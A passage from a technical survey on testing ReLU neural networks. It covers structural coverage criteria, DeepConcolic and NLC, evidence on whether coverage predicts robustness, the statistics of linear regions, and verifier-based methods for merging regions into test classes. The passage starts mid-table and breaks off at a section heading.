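| (2.2, −0.2) | on | off | on | off |
| (0.1, 0.1) | on | on | off | off |

Sign-sign coverage is now 100%, although the tests have visited only four of the 13 regions. The criterion is also weaker than the original MC/DC, because a neuron can change its value while staying on, whereas a program condition that stays true doesn't change at all. Between (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.2, 2.2), h₃ rises from 0.4 to 1.0. If it had stayed at 0.4, y would have remained on, so the pair doesn't show that h₁ switches y by itself.

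Sun and colleagues add three criteria that involve changes in neuron values. In value-sign coverage, the later neuron switches although no neuron in the earlier layer does. In sign-value coverage, one earlier neuron switches and the later neuron changes its value substantially without switching. In value-value coverage, none of these neurons switches, but the later one changes its value substantially. The tester must decide what counts as substantial. The experiments used a factor of 2 for sign-value coverage and 5 for value-value coverage, choices that Sun and colleagues admit are experimental.

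There are far fewer pairs of neighbouring hidden neurons to cover than activation patterns. The largest MNIST network tested has 378 hidden neurons in five layers, which allows 2³⁷⁸ patterns but only 22,852 such pairs. Keeping only the ten strongest connections into each neuron would reduce this to 3,020 pairs, and this shortcut gave similar coverage in the experiments. Across ten MNIST networks, the generated tests reached between 86.7% and 100% sign-sign coverage, and 5.8% to 18.9% of the test pairs were adversarial examples.

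### Neuron coverage and DeepGauge

In 2017, the testing tool DeepXplore introduced a much simpler criterion called neuron coverage, the share of hidden neurons that at least one test switches on. It doesn't account for combinations of neurons or require each neuron to be off in some test. In the example network, the single input (0.8, 0.6) reaches 100% coverage.

High neuron coverage can be easy to reach, even on real networks. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (Sekhon, 2019) reports 100% neuron coverage of LeNet-1, a small digit classifier, with two inputs, though further tests still exposed many failures. The paper proposes a finer criterion that considers three neurons at a time, two from one layer and one from the next, and requires the tests to produce every on-off combination of each pair among them. On three digit classifiers, 550 generated tests reached an average of 98.5%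 neuron coverage but only 31% coverage under the finer criterion.

Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018), in *DeepGauge*, use the neurons' values instead of just their on-off states. They first run the training data through the network and record each neuron's lowest and highest output. From these they define several criteria:

- k-multisection coverage divides each neuron's range into k equal sections and measures the share of sections that the tests reach.
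- Neuron boundary coverage measures how often the tests push neurons below or above their recorded ranges, counting each end of each range once. Strong neuron activation coverage counts only the upper ends.
- Top-k neuron coverage measures the share of neurons that are among the k most active in their layer for at least one test. A related measure counts the different combinations of top-k neurons across all layers.

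In ReLU networks, tests usually can't satisfy the half of the boundary criterion that requires a neuron's output to fall below its training minimum. If the neuron is off for any training input, that minimum is 0, and no test can produce a lower output.

The multisection criterion can require many tests, but it still treats each neuron separately. A test reaches one section of every neuron at once, so 1,000 sections per neuron require at least 1,000 tests, and in principle 1,000 could be enough for a network of any size. The following comparison uses a network with five inputs and three layers of 100 neurons, and the two-input example with 13 regions:

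| Criterion | To cover in the larger network | Fewest tests in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Full pattern coverage | about 2 × 10¹⁰ regions | 13 |
| Sign-sign coverage | 20,000 pairs | 4 |
| Top-1 neuron coverage | 300 neurons | 3 |
| Neuron coverage | 300 neurons | 1 |
| 1,000-section coverage | 300,000 sections | at least 1,000 |

Counting top-k combinations has the opposite weakness to neuron coverage. The count rises with almost every new image, so it mainly measures how many images were tested. With k = 3, the 10,000 MNIST test images produced 9,684 different combinations in the digit classifier LeNet-5. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, 5,000 images produced 4,999 combinations in the network ResNet-50.

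Ma and colleagues also added adversarial examples to the ordinary test images. On LeNet-5, adding examples from one attack method raised 1,000-section coverage from 68.5% to 73.8% and boundary coverage from 8.6% to 13.4%. They conclude that higher coverage may indicate a better chance of finding defects. But the added examples doubled the size of the test set, and they did not compare this with adding the same number of ordinary images, so part of the rise may have come from having more inputs.

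### Generating inputs for a chosen pattern

Once a criterion has identified an uncovered neuron or pair, the tester needs an input that covers it. Random inputs rarely help with the difficult cases. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks*, adapt a method from program testing that alternates between running concrete inputs and solving symbolic constraints. Their tool, DeepConcolic, increases neuron coverage in the following steps:

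1. Run the existing tests and find the neuron that comes closest to switching on, after adjusting for the typical size of values in its layer.
2. Take the test that came closest and fix the on-off states of all neurons in the preceding layers.
3. Solve a linear program for the nearest input that keeps those states and switches the chosen neuron on.
4. Add the new input to the test set if it is close enough to an input with a known label, and repeat.

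In the example, starting from (0.1, 0.1), where y is off, the linear program keeps h₁ and h₂ on and h₃ off and requires x₁ + x₂ to exceed 0.4. If distance means the largest change to any input, the solution lies just beyond (0.2, 0.2). The program doesn't have to specify a whole activation pattern because it leaves later neurons unconstrained. It searches only one region of the preceding layers, so finding no solution there doesn't prove that the neuron can never switch on.

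Starting from a single image, DeepConcolic reached 97.6% neuron coverage on an MNIST network and 85.0% on a CIFAR10 network when it limited the largest change to any pixel. DeepXplore reached 81% to 83% on MNIST and 78% to 83% on CIFAR10, depending on its settings, but finished in seconds.

On MNIST, 13.93% of the tests that DeepConcolic generated for neuron coverage were adversarial examples, compared with 0.02% for the stricter sign-sign coverage. The comparison isn't perfectly matched, because the sign-sign runs started from 1,000 images and covered only some of the neurons. Still, the other tool for sign-sign coverage had produced adversarial examples at a rate of 5.8% or more on its MNIST networks. The difference between the tools under the same criterion suggests that the rate depends heavily on how the search works and which changes it allows.

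*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*, a short paper from 2019, reaches a similar conclusion. It reports that adversarial examples occur throughout the finely divided space these criteria define, while natural examples are very sparse there. It attributes earlier successes mainly to searches aimed at adversarial examples rather than to high coverage.

### Does higher coverage find more faults?

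In *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019) trained 25 image classifiers on MNIST and CIFAR10. They attacked each classifier with three methods and retrained it separately on the adversarial examples from each attack, which gave 100 networks, including the originals. Training, attacks and measurements took more than 6,100 GPU hours.

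For each network, they measured the coverage of the standard test images and estimated robustness. They used two estimates of robustness, a bound on how strongly the output can react to a change in the input and the CLEVER score, which estimates how small a change can alter the classification. They then calculated Kendall's rank correlation between coverage and each estimate. It is 1 if the network with higher coverage is more robust in every pair of networks, and −1 if it is less robust in every pair.

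Neuron coverage had a weak negative correlation with the CLEVER score, between −0.16 and −0.29, and no significant correlation with the other measure. Strong neuron activation coverage had a weak positive correlation with the CLEVER score, but only on CIFAR10. In the retraining experiments, larger increases in coverage didn't go with larger gains in robustness. The results varied between network families, and those for GoogLeNet were often the opposite of the others.

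These results are evidence against treating coverage as a sign of a robust network. They are less informative about choosing tests, because the first comparison used the same images for every network on a dataset, while a tester has one network and wants to know which of two test sets will find more of its faults.

Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, come closer to answering that question by changing coverage deliberately. They added a term to existing attack algorithms that rewards activating a more varied set of neurons. The resulting tests found fewer defects, looked less natural and favoured some predicted classes more strongly. Some loss is to be expected when a second goal is added to an attack, but the experiment still shows that optimising for neuron coverage can make a test set worse.

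In *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020) compared coverage-guided generation of adversarial examples with gradient-based attacks. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022) report in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* that the coverage-guided method was less effective, and that Yan and colleagues doubt that the existing criteria are useful.

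### NLC and the dispute over it

One response was to look for a better criterion. Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, argue that on-off states and separate neurons are the wrong units, because neurons produce continuous values that vary together. Their criterion, NLC (short for Neural Coverage), gives up the division into regions and measures how widely the outputs of each layer spread over a test set. For a layer ℓ with m neurons,

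$$\mathrm{NLC}_\ell = \frac{1}{m^2} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \big|\operatorname{cov}(a_i, a_j)\big|$$

where cov(aᵢ, aⱼ) is the covariance of two neurons' outputs. With i = j, it is the variance of one neuron. The total is the sum over all layers.

To compare criteria, Yuan and colleagues took 100 test images and made noisy copies of them, once as many as the original test set contained and once ten times as many. A good criterion, they argue, should score the original test set highest because it is more varied. For a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR10, these were the increases over the coverage that the training data had already reached:

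| Test set | Neuron coverage | NLC |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 original images | 2.15% | 1.03 |
| 100,000 noisy copies | 4.54% | 0.47 |
| 10,000 noisy copies | 2.52% | 0.05 |

Most of the older criteria also gave their highest scores to the largest set, which supports the suspicion that the earlier DeepGauge results partly reflect the number of images. NLC was 1.0 for the ordinary test set, and 2.4 and 22.9 for adversarial examples from two attacks. When Yuan and colleagues used the criteria to guide random changes to images, NLC led to the most failures. They left out sign-sign coverage because it was too slow for networks of this size.

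Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) objected in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* that NLC isn't a proper coverage criterion, because adding tests can lower it. For example, if two tests give a neuron the values 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two more tests with the values 5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5.

Yuan and colleagues anticipated this, so they update the value only when it rises. The result then depends on the order of the tests. If 5 and −5 come first, the final value is 62.5, but if 10 and −10 come first, it is 100. Kim and colleagues shuffled real test sets 20 times and found differences of up to 4.22% on CIFAR10 and 10.42% on ImageNet. They also found that the last layer contributed more than 89% of the total.

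NLC has no maximum either, so developers can't use it to tell when testing is complete. Yuan and colleagues address this in their original work, arguing that network coverage isn't directly comparable to software coverage and that developers should just try to maximise NLC. Kim and colleagues accept that NLC can guide automatic test generation and describe that part of the evaluation as properly designed.

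Kim and colleagues also object to Yuan and colleagues' assumption that images with adversarial changes too weak to alter the prediction make a poor test set. They checked this with 101 mutants, which are versions of a network with deliberately introduced faults. The original images detected 44 of them and the altered images 46. That difference is too small to show that the altered images are better, but the result undermines the assumption that they are clearly worse. Two of the critics, Jinhan Kim and Shin Yoo, had earlier proposed surprise adequacy, whose coverage measures were among those that NLC outperformed.

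Full pattern coverage avoids all three formal problems because adding a test never lowers it, the order of tests doesn't affect it, and its maximum is 100%. Dong, Harel-Canada, Yuan and their colleagues examined other criteria, so their results don't show whether one test per region finds more faults in a small network, but they do make it unsafe to assume that it does.

Kim and colleagues recommend judging a criterion by faults that developers make, or by mutants, instead of by adversarial examples alone. A tester with a small network could follow this advice by choosing one input from each of 1,000 regions, drawing another 1,000 inputs at random from the permitted range, and counting how many mutants each set detects. The set chosen by region would have to detect clearly more mutants to justify computing the regions.

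## Checking whether inputs in a region belong together

Testing one input per region makes sense only if that input represents the others. The network applies the same affine function to all inputs in a region, but a tester also needs to know whether they all get the same label and whether that label is correct.

### Formula, label and correctness

Suppose the two-input network with output y sounds an alarm when y is above 0. The requirement is that, for positive inputs, the alarm sounds exactly when x₁ + x₂ lies between 0.5 and 1.5. The following two inputs both have the pattern 1101, so they lie in the same region:

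| Input | x₁ + x₂ | y = x₁ + x₂ − 0.4 | Network | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.25, 0.2) | 0.45 | 0.05 | alarm | no alarm |
| (0.5, 0.4) | 0.9 | 0.5 | alarm | alarm |

Both inputs have the same formula and label, but the alarm at (0.25, 0.2) is wrong, as it is for every input in this region whose coordinates sum to less than 0.5. These inputs fill about 11% of the region's area, so a tester would need 27 random tests in the region for a 95% chance of finding the fault.

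Inputs in the same region get the same label here only because the alarm depends on whether y is on, which the activation pattern records. If the three-neuron network without y sounded the alarm when f was above 0.4, the inputs (0.1, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.4) would share the pattern 110, but only (0.5, 0.4) would set off the alarm.

Most classifiers work like this three-neuron alarm. The network typically chooses the label with the highest output, as *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) describes. Because the outputs are affine inside a region, each label occupies at most one convex part of it, and a classifier with ten classes can divide a region into up to ten parts.

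Wherever both the network's label and the required label are constant, the network is either right on every input or wrong on every input. In region 1101, the required label changes at x₁ + x₂ = 0.5, and cutting the region along this line separates the false alarms from the correct ones. The tester gets this line from the requirement because it can't be derived from the weights. Nobody can write down such a boundary for photographs of pedestrians.

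A network can also be correct throughout a region even if its label changes within that region. If the requirement set the lower limit at 0.4 instead of 0.5, the three-neuron alarm would be right everywhere in region 110, both where it sounds and where it stays silent.

### The same task can produce different regions

The regions have little to do with the task. For example, suppose we add two identical neurons, max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 0.5), to the first layer and feed them into y with weights 1 and −1. Their contributions cancel for every input, so the output doesn't change. But their shared border cuts three of the 13 regions in two, making 16, and separates (0.25, 0.2) from (0.5, 0.4). The alarm is now wrong throughout one point's region and right throughout the other's. If the neurons switched at x₁ + x₂ = 0.7 instead, they would only split off some inputs with correct answers and leave the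 wrong alarms mixed with right ones.

Stargalla and colleagues point out that linear regions depend only on the function, so cancelling neurons can't change them. Retraining can, because it usually produces a slightly different function. Suppose retraining from another random seed produces a neuron h₃ that switches at x₁ + x₂ = 0.8 instead of 1 and has weight −1.5 instead of −2. For positive inputs, the alarm still sounds exactly when the sum lies between 0.4 and 1.6. But (0.5, 0.4) now has the pattern 1111 while (0.25, 0.2) still has 1101, so they no longer share a region.

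In larger networks, too, the regions can change a lot while the task stays the same. In Gaines and Bi's networks with five inputs and two layers of 16 neurons, the number of regions had a standard deviation of 18% across runs. Each run used new starting weights and a new dataset of the same kind, so changing only the starting weights may produce less variation.

Changing the training method can have a larger effect. Region counts on the same kind of slice differed by a factor of almost ten between Muthivhi and van Zyl's image encoders.

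Wei, Qi and Shen (2026), in *Region Seeding via Pre-Activation Regularization*, add regions near the data by penalising large inputs to the ReLUs, mostly early in training. An input close to zero usually means the neuron's border passes close to the data point, so the penalty pulls borders towards the data. The penalty increased the number of regions on toy datasets, and on ImageNet the final accuracy was comparable to or slightly higher than without it.

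A tester therefore can't reuse region-based classes on a retrained network. Even the activation patterns can't be compared across the two networks, because neuron 17 in one doesn't correspond to any particular neuron in the other.

### How many data points share a region

If a region contains many of the inputs that the system will receive, one test there could at least provide evidence about the rest. He, Lei and colleagues (2021), in *Neural networks behave as hash encoders*, measured how often this happens. They ran n images through a trained network, counted the number m of different activation patterns, and calculated the redundancy ratio

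$$\frac{n - m}{n}$$

The ratio is 0 if every image has its own region and close to 1 if the images all share a few regions. It was almost 0 for a range of fully connected and convolutional networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR10. The 60,000 MNIST training images therefore occupy nearly 60,000 regions, about 6,000 for each digit. Running one test for every occupied region would mean testing almost every image.

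The main exceptions were very narrow networks. On MNIST, the ratio was near 1 for the narrowest networks with one hidden layer, because three neurons have at most eight patterns and can't separate 60,000 images. The ratio fell to almost 0 as the layer became wider. On CIFAR10, even the narrowest networks with five hidden layers had a ratio of only about 0.1 on the training images.

He and colleagues found a ratio of almost 0 on MNIST before training as well, so two images can lie in different regions even if the network hasn't learned to distinguish them.

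New images also tend to fall into new regions. According to *Test Sample Accuracy Scales with Training Sample Density in Neural Networks* (2021), test samples in deep networks overwhelmingly produce activation patterns that did not occur in training. Even perfect results on the regions that contain training images therefore give no direct evidence about the regions where most later images will fall.

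Inputs share an activation pattern more often if the tester looks at a single layer. In networks with five layers of 40 neurons, He and colleagues found that almost every CIFAR10 image had its own pattern in the first layer, and that more images shared a pattern in later layers.

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) counts the activation patterns in the two feed-forward blocks of a small transformer. A sample of 220,738 internal vectors produced 67,313 patterns in the first block and 145,834 in the second, or about 3.3 and 1.5 vectors per pattern. The regions defined by these patterns divide the space of each block's inputs, not the space of texts. Because the blocks have no biases, multiplying a vector by a positive number never changes its pattern, so each region is a cone.

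When a controller has few input variables, many test inputs can fall in the same region. For example, a million random inputs to the ACAS Xu network with 39,835 regions would average 25 per region. Inputs in the same region share a formula, but whether they also share a correct answer depends on the requirement, as with the alarm.

### Regions with data are not typical regions

If a tester instead listed the regions and picked some at random, most would contain no data. Gaines and Bi drew 10,000 training points for each of their three networks trained on real data and looked up the regions that contained them. The search had listed 8 million regions for the house-price network, and 10,000 points can occupy at most 10,000 regions, one for every 800 listed. If the network has 1.53 trillion regions in total, as the one-layer formula predicts, at most one region in 150 million contains one of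 these points.

Regions that contain data tend to have more than 2d facets, although the average over all regions is at most 2d. Gaines and Bi repeated the count after every training epoch of one MNIST network and found that the data gradually came to lie in regions with more neighbours. They don't yet have a full explanation for this.

Regions containing data were unbounded more often than regions in general in the two image classifiers, but less often in the house-price network. Gaines and Bi suggest that a classifier may need most of its borders between the classes, which leaves the data in the outer regions, while a network that predicts prices has to fit the data points. Only the house-price result applies to regions of the input space, because the classifiers' regions divide a space of internal features.

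### How large regions are and how many labels they contain

Although few images share a region, regions may still be large in some directions. Zhang and Wu (2020), in *Empirical Studies on the Properties of Linear Regions in Deep Neural Networks*, trained six MNIST classifiers, each with three layers of 1,024 neurons. They varied the learning rate and, in some networks, added batch normalisation or dropout, which switches off random neurons during training.

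For 1,000 test images, they then searched the surrounding region for the point where each of the ten digits had its highest predicted probability. If the network actually chose that digit there, they counted it as a label present in the region. They also recorded the distance from the test image to the farthest of the ten points:

| Training | Learning rate | Test accuracy | Labels per region | Farthest point |
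|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.001 | 97.8% | 1.116 | 26.35 |
| Standard | 0.0001 | 98.0% | 8.766 | 23.81 |
| Batch normalisation | 0.001 | 97.9% | 1.083 | 14.90 |
| Batch normalisation | 0.0001 | 98.3% | 2.622 | 7.61 |
| Dropout | 0.001 | 97.5% | 1.012 | 25.28 |
| Dropout | 0.0001 | 98.2% | 1.048 | 25.41 |

In four of the six networks, the region around a digit reached farther than the typical distance between two images of random noise, which is about 23 for pixels ranging from −1 to 1. Since hardly any two real images share a region, these regions are probably long in some directions and thin in the directions in which digits vary.

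Zhang and Wu measured how thin a region is by the radius of the largest ball that fits inside it. This radius was usually smaller in regions on the boundary between classes than in regions containing test images. It isn't a reliable substitute for volume, because Gaines and Bi found that the two weren't closely correlated in their MNIST classifier.

He et al. measured regions along random directions and found that wider networks had shorter regions around the data. They suggest that training shrinks the regions near the data and leaves distant ones mostly unchanged. They support this with a redundancy ratio above 0.8 for random points from a ball of radius 1. The comparison with MNIST digits isn't quite fair, because these random points are at most 2 apart, while two digits are typically about 10 apart, so the random points would share regions more often anyway. However, the regions around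 the random points also tended to be longer, which the smaller distances between points don't explain.

The number of labels per region depends heavily on how the network is trained. With dropout and the higher learning rate, the average was 1.012, so at most 12 of the 1,000 regions contained more than one label. With standard training and the lower rate, the average was 8.766, so at least 863 regions contained more than one, yet this network was slightly more accurate. Batch normalisation also lowered the number here, but Zhang and Wu report that it didn't in convolutional networks.

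Hanin and Rolnick conjectured that a network is unlikely to classify two points in the same linear region differently, but Zhang and Wu conclude that their results contradict this. The conjecture clearly fails for standard training at the lower rate but holds for almost all the regions they examined in the dropout networks. Some of the extra labels may occur only on images that don't look like digits, since the search covered every combination of pixel values in the region. A tester can't assume that a particular network gives every input in a region the same label, but can check this with linear programs.

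None of these figures measures correctness. If the network misclassifies a 4 as a 9 and labels every input in that region 9, the region still counts as perfectly uniform.

### Do groups of regions belong together?

The evidence is more favourable for groups of regions with similar patterns. He et al. classified each MNIST test image by the training images whose patterns were most similar to its own. This gave the correct digit for 98.6% to 99.5% of the test images in five convolutional networks. The patterns predicted the class poorly before training, so training brings the patterns of a class closer together.

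The method is about as accurate as the networks themselves, so it may well fail on the same unusual images, which are the ones a tester most wants to find. It was also much less accurate on harder images, reaching only about 50% on CIFAR10 with fully connected networks, again similar to the networks' own accuracy.

In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022), Black, Sharkey and colleagues propose groups of neighbouring regions, rather than single neurons, as the basic units for explaining what a network has learned. A single neuron often responds to unrelated things; one in the image classifier InceptionV1 responds to both dog noses and metal poles. Black and colleagues suggest that nearby regions should share a meaning because the network transforms their inputs in similar ways.

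They tested this on hidden layers of InceptionV1 and the language model GPT-2. When they grouped internal vectors by closeness, most groups had a single recognisable meaning, such as a type of animal or an emotional state. Grouping them by activation pattern also produced meaningful groups, including one for "http" and "https" and another for words that describe patients in medical trials.

This supports the idea that groups of regions can have a meaning, but not that a single region does. Grouping the vectors directly also works, so the meaning may come only from how close the vectors are to each other, with the region borders adding little. GPT-2 uses GELU rather than ReLU, so its activation patterns don't mark exact linear regions.

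Black and colleagues also tested whether borders are denser between images of different classes. For each pair of images, they counted the neurons in the later layers of InceptionV1 that switched on or off from one image to the other, then divided by the distance between the images' internal vectors. Pairs from different classes had more borders per unit of distance than pairs from the same class, but only in the trained network, and the difference grew towards the output. This result fits Özkan and Hirsch's finding that training removes borders between examples of the same class and adds them between classes.

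The difference was statistically clear but small, so two images of the same class had almost as many borders between them, relative to their distance, as two images of different classes. Crossing even many borders is therefore weak evidence that the meaning has changed. Conversely, when Black and colleagues scaled up an internal vector in another test, the predicted class often changed in places with few borders.

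### Larger groups contain fewer errors

Craighero, Angaroni and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating the Compositional Structure Of Deep Neural Networks*, come closest to measuring correctness. They grouped MNIST images in three small networks, each with five hidden layers, as follows:

1. Put images with the same pattern in the last hidden layer into one group.
2. If the network gives the images in a group different labels, split the group by the patterns of the previous layer.
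3. Continue backwards until splitting no longer makes the labels more uniform, the group has only one image, or no layers remain.

These groups are usually larger than activation regions because they don't fix the pattern of every layer. *A Quotient Homology Theory of Representation in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that inputs with the same pattern in one layer need not share an affine function. In the alarm network, the second layer consists only of y, and "y on" covers six regions with six different formulas.

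The groups contained about three to five images on average, but the largest had up to 2,000. Most misclassified images were alone in their groups, while correctly classified images tended to be in much larger ones. Small groups also contained more images that the network had classified correctly at some point in training and later misclassified. Group size here means the number of images, so these results don't show that geometrically larger regions are more reliable.

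Most small groups, including those with a single image, are probably classified correctly. The most accurate network classified 98.3% of images correctly and had about one group for every four images. If that accuracy applies to the grouped images, fewer than 7% of the groups can contain an error. Still, the result gives a tester who can label only a limited number of images a reason to start with those in small groups.

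*Test Sample Accuracy Scales with Training Sample Density in Neural Networks* estimates a region's reliability from the training samples in that region and in others, giving each a weight. The farther a test sample lies from regions with many correctly classified training samples, the less likely the network is to classify it correctly.

Gaines and Bi recommend measuring this distance by counting the facets on the shortest path between two regions, rather than the neurons that differ between their patterns. They object that the neuron count can miss borders that a path has to cross more than once. In the alarm network, the patterns for (0.1, 0.1) and (0.85, 0.85) differ only in h₃, but every path between their regions crosses at least three facets because y switches on and off again along the way.

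Neighbouring regions may differ too little to need separate tests. Zhang and Wu moved up to 0.2 away from each of 1,000 test images in 100 random directions along which the class scores initially stay constant. In each new region, they found the change to the image that would most affect the choice between the two leading classes. This change was usually similar to the one in the original region, though they note that the similarity falls rapidly in deeper networks.

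*Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?* (2022) reports that the density of regions kept rising as image classifiers became wider, but that neighbouring regions became more alike once the networks were large enough to fit every training example. A wider network can therefore have many more regions to test without a proportional increase in the kinds of behaviour to find.

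## Merging regions into larger test classes

A network often behaves similarly in neighbouring regions, so a tester may not need a separate test for each one. Several groups have tried to define larger test classes that are still based on the network's behaviour. They ignore some neurons, join regions that lead to the same outcome, or start with large classes and split them only when a test requires it.

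### Leaving neurons free

A partial activation pattern fixes the on-off states of some neurons and leaves the others free. If k neurons are free, the pattern can join up to 2^k activation regions, because each free neuron can be on or off. In the alarm network, the pattern "y on" leaves three neurons free but joins six regions rather than eight, because two combinations of their states never occur while y is on.

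In an MNIST classifier with 256 first-layer neurons, fixing the states of only ten gives at most 1,024 classes, few enough to test. But each class can then contain up to 2²⁴⁶ of the layer's 2²⁵⁶ activation patterns, and its inputs could get all ten labels. The tester therefore has to choose carefully which neurons to fix.

### Shortening the pattern of one input

Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019), in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, start from one input and free as many neurons as they can without losing a required property of the output, such as a particular label. They use a verifier, a program that proves a statement about all inputs in a set or finds a counterexample:

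1. Run the input and record its full activation pattern.
2. Free the last hidden layer and ask the verifier whether every input that follows the remaining pattern still has the property. If so, free the layer before it, and continue until the verifier finds a counterexample.
3. Fix that layer again, then free its neurons one at a time, keeping each one free if the property still holds.

Merging regions this way takes at most L + N verifier calls, where L is the number of layers and N is the number of neurons in the widest layer. For an ACAS Xu network with six layers of 50 neurons, that is 56 calls. The result is called an input property. Whenever it fixes a neuron's activation state, it also fixes the states of all the neurons that feed into that neuron, so the class is convex, like a single activation region.

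Their example has two inputs and two hidden layers of two neurons. With a and b as the outputs of the first layer, the network computes

$$a = \max(0, x_1 - x_2), \qquad b = \max(0, x_1 + x_2)$$

$$c = \max(0,\; 0.5a - 0.2b), \qquad e = \max(0,\; -0.5a + 0.1b)$$

and chooses class 1 if c is greater than e. At (1, −1), a and c are on, while b and e are off. The verifier confirms that the second layer can be freed, but freeing either a or b would let in inputs that don't belong to class 1. The input property is therefore "a on, b off", or x₁ − x₂ > 0 and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0.

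This shorter pattern leaves two neurons free and could join four regions, but it covers only one because c must be on and e must be off whenever a is on and b is off. Shortening a pattern makes it easier to read but doesn't necessarily make the class larger.

The pattern "c on, e off" joins two regions, one with b on and one with b off, and covers every input that the network puts in class 1. Gopinath and colleagues call such a pattern within one layer a layer property. The set of inputs that match it need not be convex, because the pattern doesn't fix which neurons in earlier layers are on or off.

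One method for finding layer properties in larger networks runs many inputs and records one layer's on-off states together with the network's labels. It then trains a decision tree to predict the label from these states. Each path through the tree is a partial pattern. The method discards patterns that the data contradict and uses a verifier to try to prove the rest. If the verifier finds a counterexample, the method fixes the states of more neurons in the layer and tries again.

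On an ACAS Xu network, 109,417 of 384,221 inputs followed one such pattern for "clear of conflict" in the fifth layer. However, the proof succeeded only after Gopinath and colleagues fixed 48 of that layer's 50 neurons, so the proven class may contain fewer inputs. They also derived 3,600 input properties from the pattern and proved each in about a minute on average.

A person can understand the result when the network has few inputs. The researchers fitted a box inside an input property, which gave ranges for the distance to the other aircraft, its direction and the drone's own speed. Within these ranges, the advice should be "clear of conflict" for one fixed heading and speed of the other aircraft. Domain experts confirmed that properties found in this way were valid and new. For images, the box gives a range for each of 784 pixels, which the researchers could only illustrate with sample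 pictures.

The method can also find more failures like a known one. In one example, it started from a handwritten 1 that the network misclassified as a 2 and computed a box from which a developer can sample many more images with the same wrong label.

### One pattern per label

In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) look for a single activation pattern that most inputs with the same label share. For each digit in MNIST, they run all its training images through the network and count how often each neuron is on. With a threshold δ of 0.99, for example, they fix a neuron as on if it is on for at least 99% of the images, fix it as off if it is on for at most 1%, and leave it free otherwise.

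Lowering δ fixes more neurons, so fewer images follow the pattern. The next table adds up their results for the ten digits and the 10,000 test images:

| δ | Images that follow their own digit's pattern | Cases of an image following another digit's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 9,749 | 208 |
| 0.99 | 7,815 | 24 |
| 0.95 | 2,924 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 778 | 0 |

Geng and colleagues say they can verify a significant region of the input space while covering 84% of the MNIST data. The 84% is for the digit 1, where 959 of 1,135 test images follow the pattern at δ = 0.99. The share is 78% over all ten digits and 71% for the digit 8.

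For the digit 1, the verifier Marabou proved that every image that follows this pattern gets the label 1. These images form a much larger class than an activation region. At δ = 0.99, provably no image can follow the patterns of two digits at once, but at δ = 1 it is possible to construct images that follow any two patterns.

The proof doesn't extend to every digit. Marabou searched among images that follow the 9 pattern and differ from a particular image of a 9 by at most 0.3 in any pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, and found one that the network labels 4. The 9 pattern at δ = 0.99 therefore doesn't guarantee the label 9, even though most images of a 9 follow it.

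Even a complete proof only establishes which label the network gives, and that label may be wrong. Geng and colleagues suggest that the verified pattern could serve as a candidate definition of the digit 1 that a machine can check. But the pattern comes from the network under test, so an image that a person would read as a 7 could satisfy the definition. Someone still has to look at images from the class to find such errors.

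The results are weaker on CIFAR10. For a convolutional network with 2,568 ReLUs, no pattern exists at δ = 1. With patterns at δ = 0.9, the researchers verified three of seven images against changes of up to 0.12 per pixel, ten times the usual limit. They considered only one competing label for each image, so these results are far from a proof for a whole class.

### Finding the neurons that matter

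Fixing every neuron that is nearly always on or off makes a pattern longer than the proof requires. Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, therefore look for minimal patterns, where freeing any further neuron would break the guarantee. They offer three ways to find them:

- The conservative method frees one neuron at a time and keeps it free only if Marabou can still prove the property.
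- The statistical method uses random sampling to need fewer of these slow proofs.
- The optimistic method uses adversarial examples to guess which neurons are essential and calls the verifier only at the end.

An example from ACAS Xu shows how much this helps. On a two-dimensional slice of the input space, the researchers measured how much of the area with the advice "weak left" each method can verify:

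| Basis of the verified area | Share covered |
|---|---|
| Boxes around three inputs | 4.23% |
| One pattern shared by the three inputs | 10.61% |
| One pattern from all "weak left" data | 26.36% |
| The same pattern after freeing unnecessary neurons | 32.43% |

The best pattern covers almost eight times as much as the boxes but leaves out two thirds of the area, so a tester would need more than one pattern per label even for this small network. For the large image network VGG-19, *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* only estimates the essential neurons, because current verifiers can't prove the patterns.

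### Merging by outcome in a decision graph

A typed affine decision structure represents a ReLU network as an equivalent decision graph. Each inner node tests whether the input satisfies a linear inequality, and each end node contains an affine function. "Typed" means that every function has a fixed number of inputs and outputs, so that the graphs of successive layers can be composed.

To build the graph, the tester takes each neuron in turn and adds a question to every path on which that neuron can still be either on or off. The tester uses a linear program to remove answers that no input can produce. For the alarm network, this gives 12 questions and 13 paths, one path per activation region.

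The tester can merge end nodes without changing the network's output. Merging the seven end nodes where y is 0 into one leaves seven in total, one for each affine region. If only the alarm matters, two end nodes are enough, with six paths leading to "alarm" and seven to "no alarm". The tester can also merge identical parts of the graph higher up.

The method loses no accuracy, and each path is an explanation that a person can check if it is short. But the tester has to build the paths before merging them, and if the paths share no parts, every region needs its own. This limits the method to roughly the networks whose regions a tester can list. For an image classifier, each question along a path would also involve hundreds of pixels.

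A class such as "no alarm" is also too coarse for choosing tests, because it joins the two separate areas of zero output that each need their own tests. The tester should therefore keep the paths as a record of what each test has covered.

### The Bremen method for driverless trains

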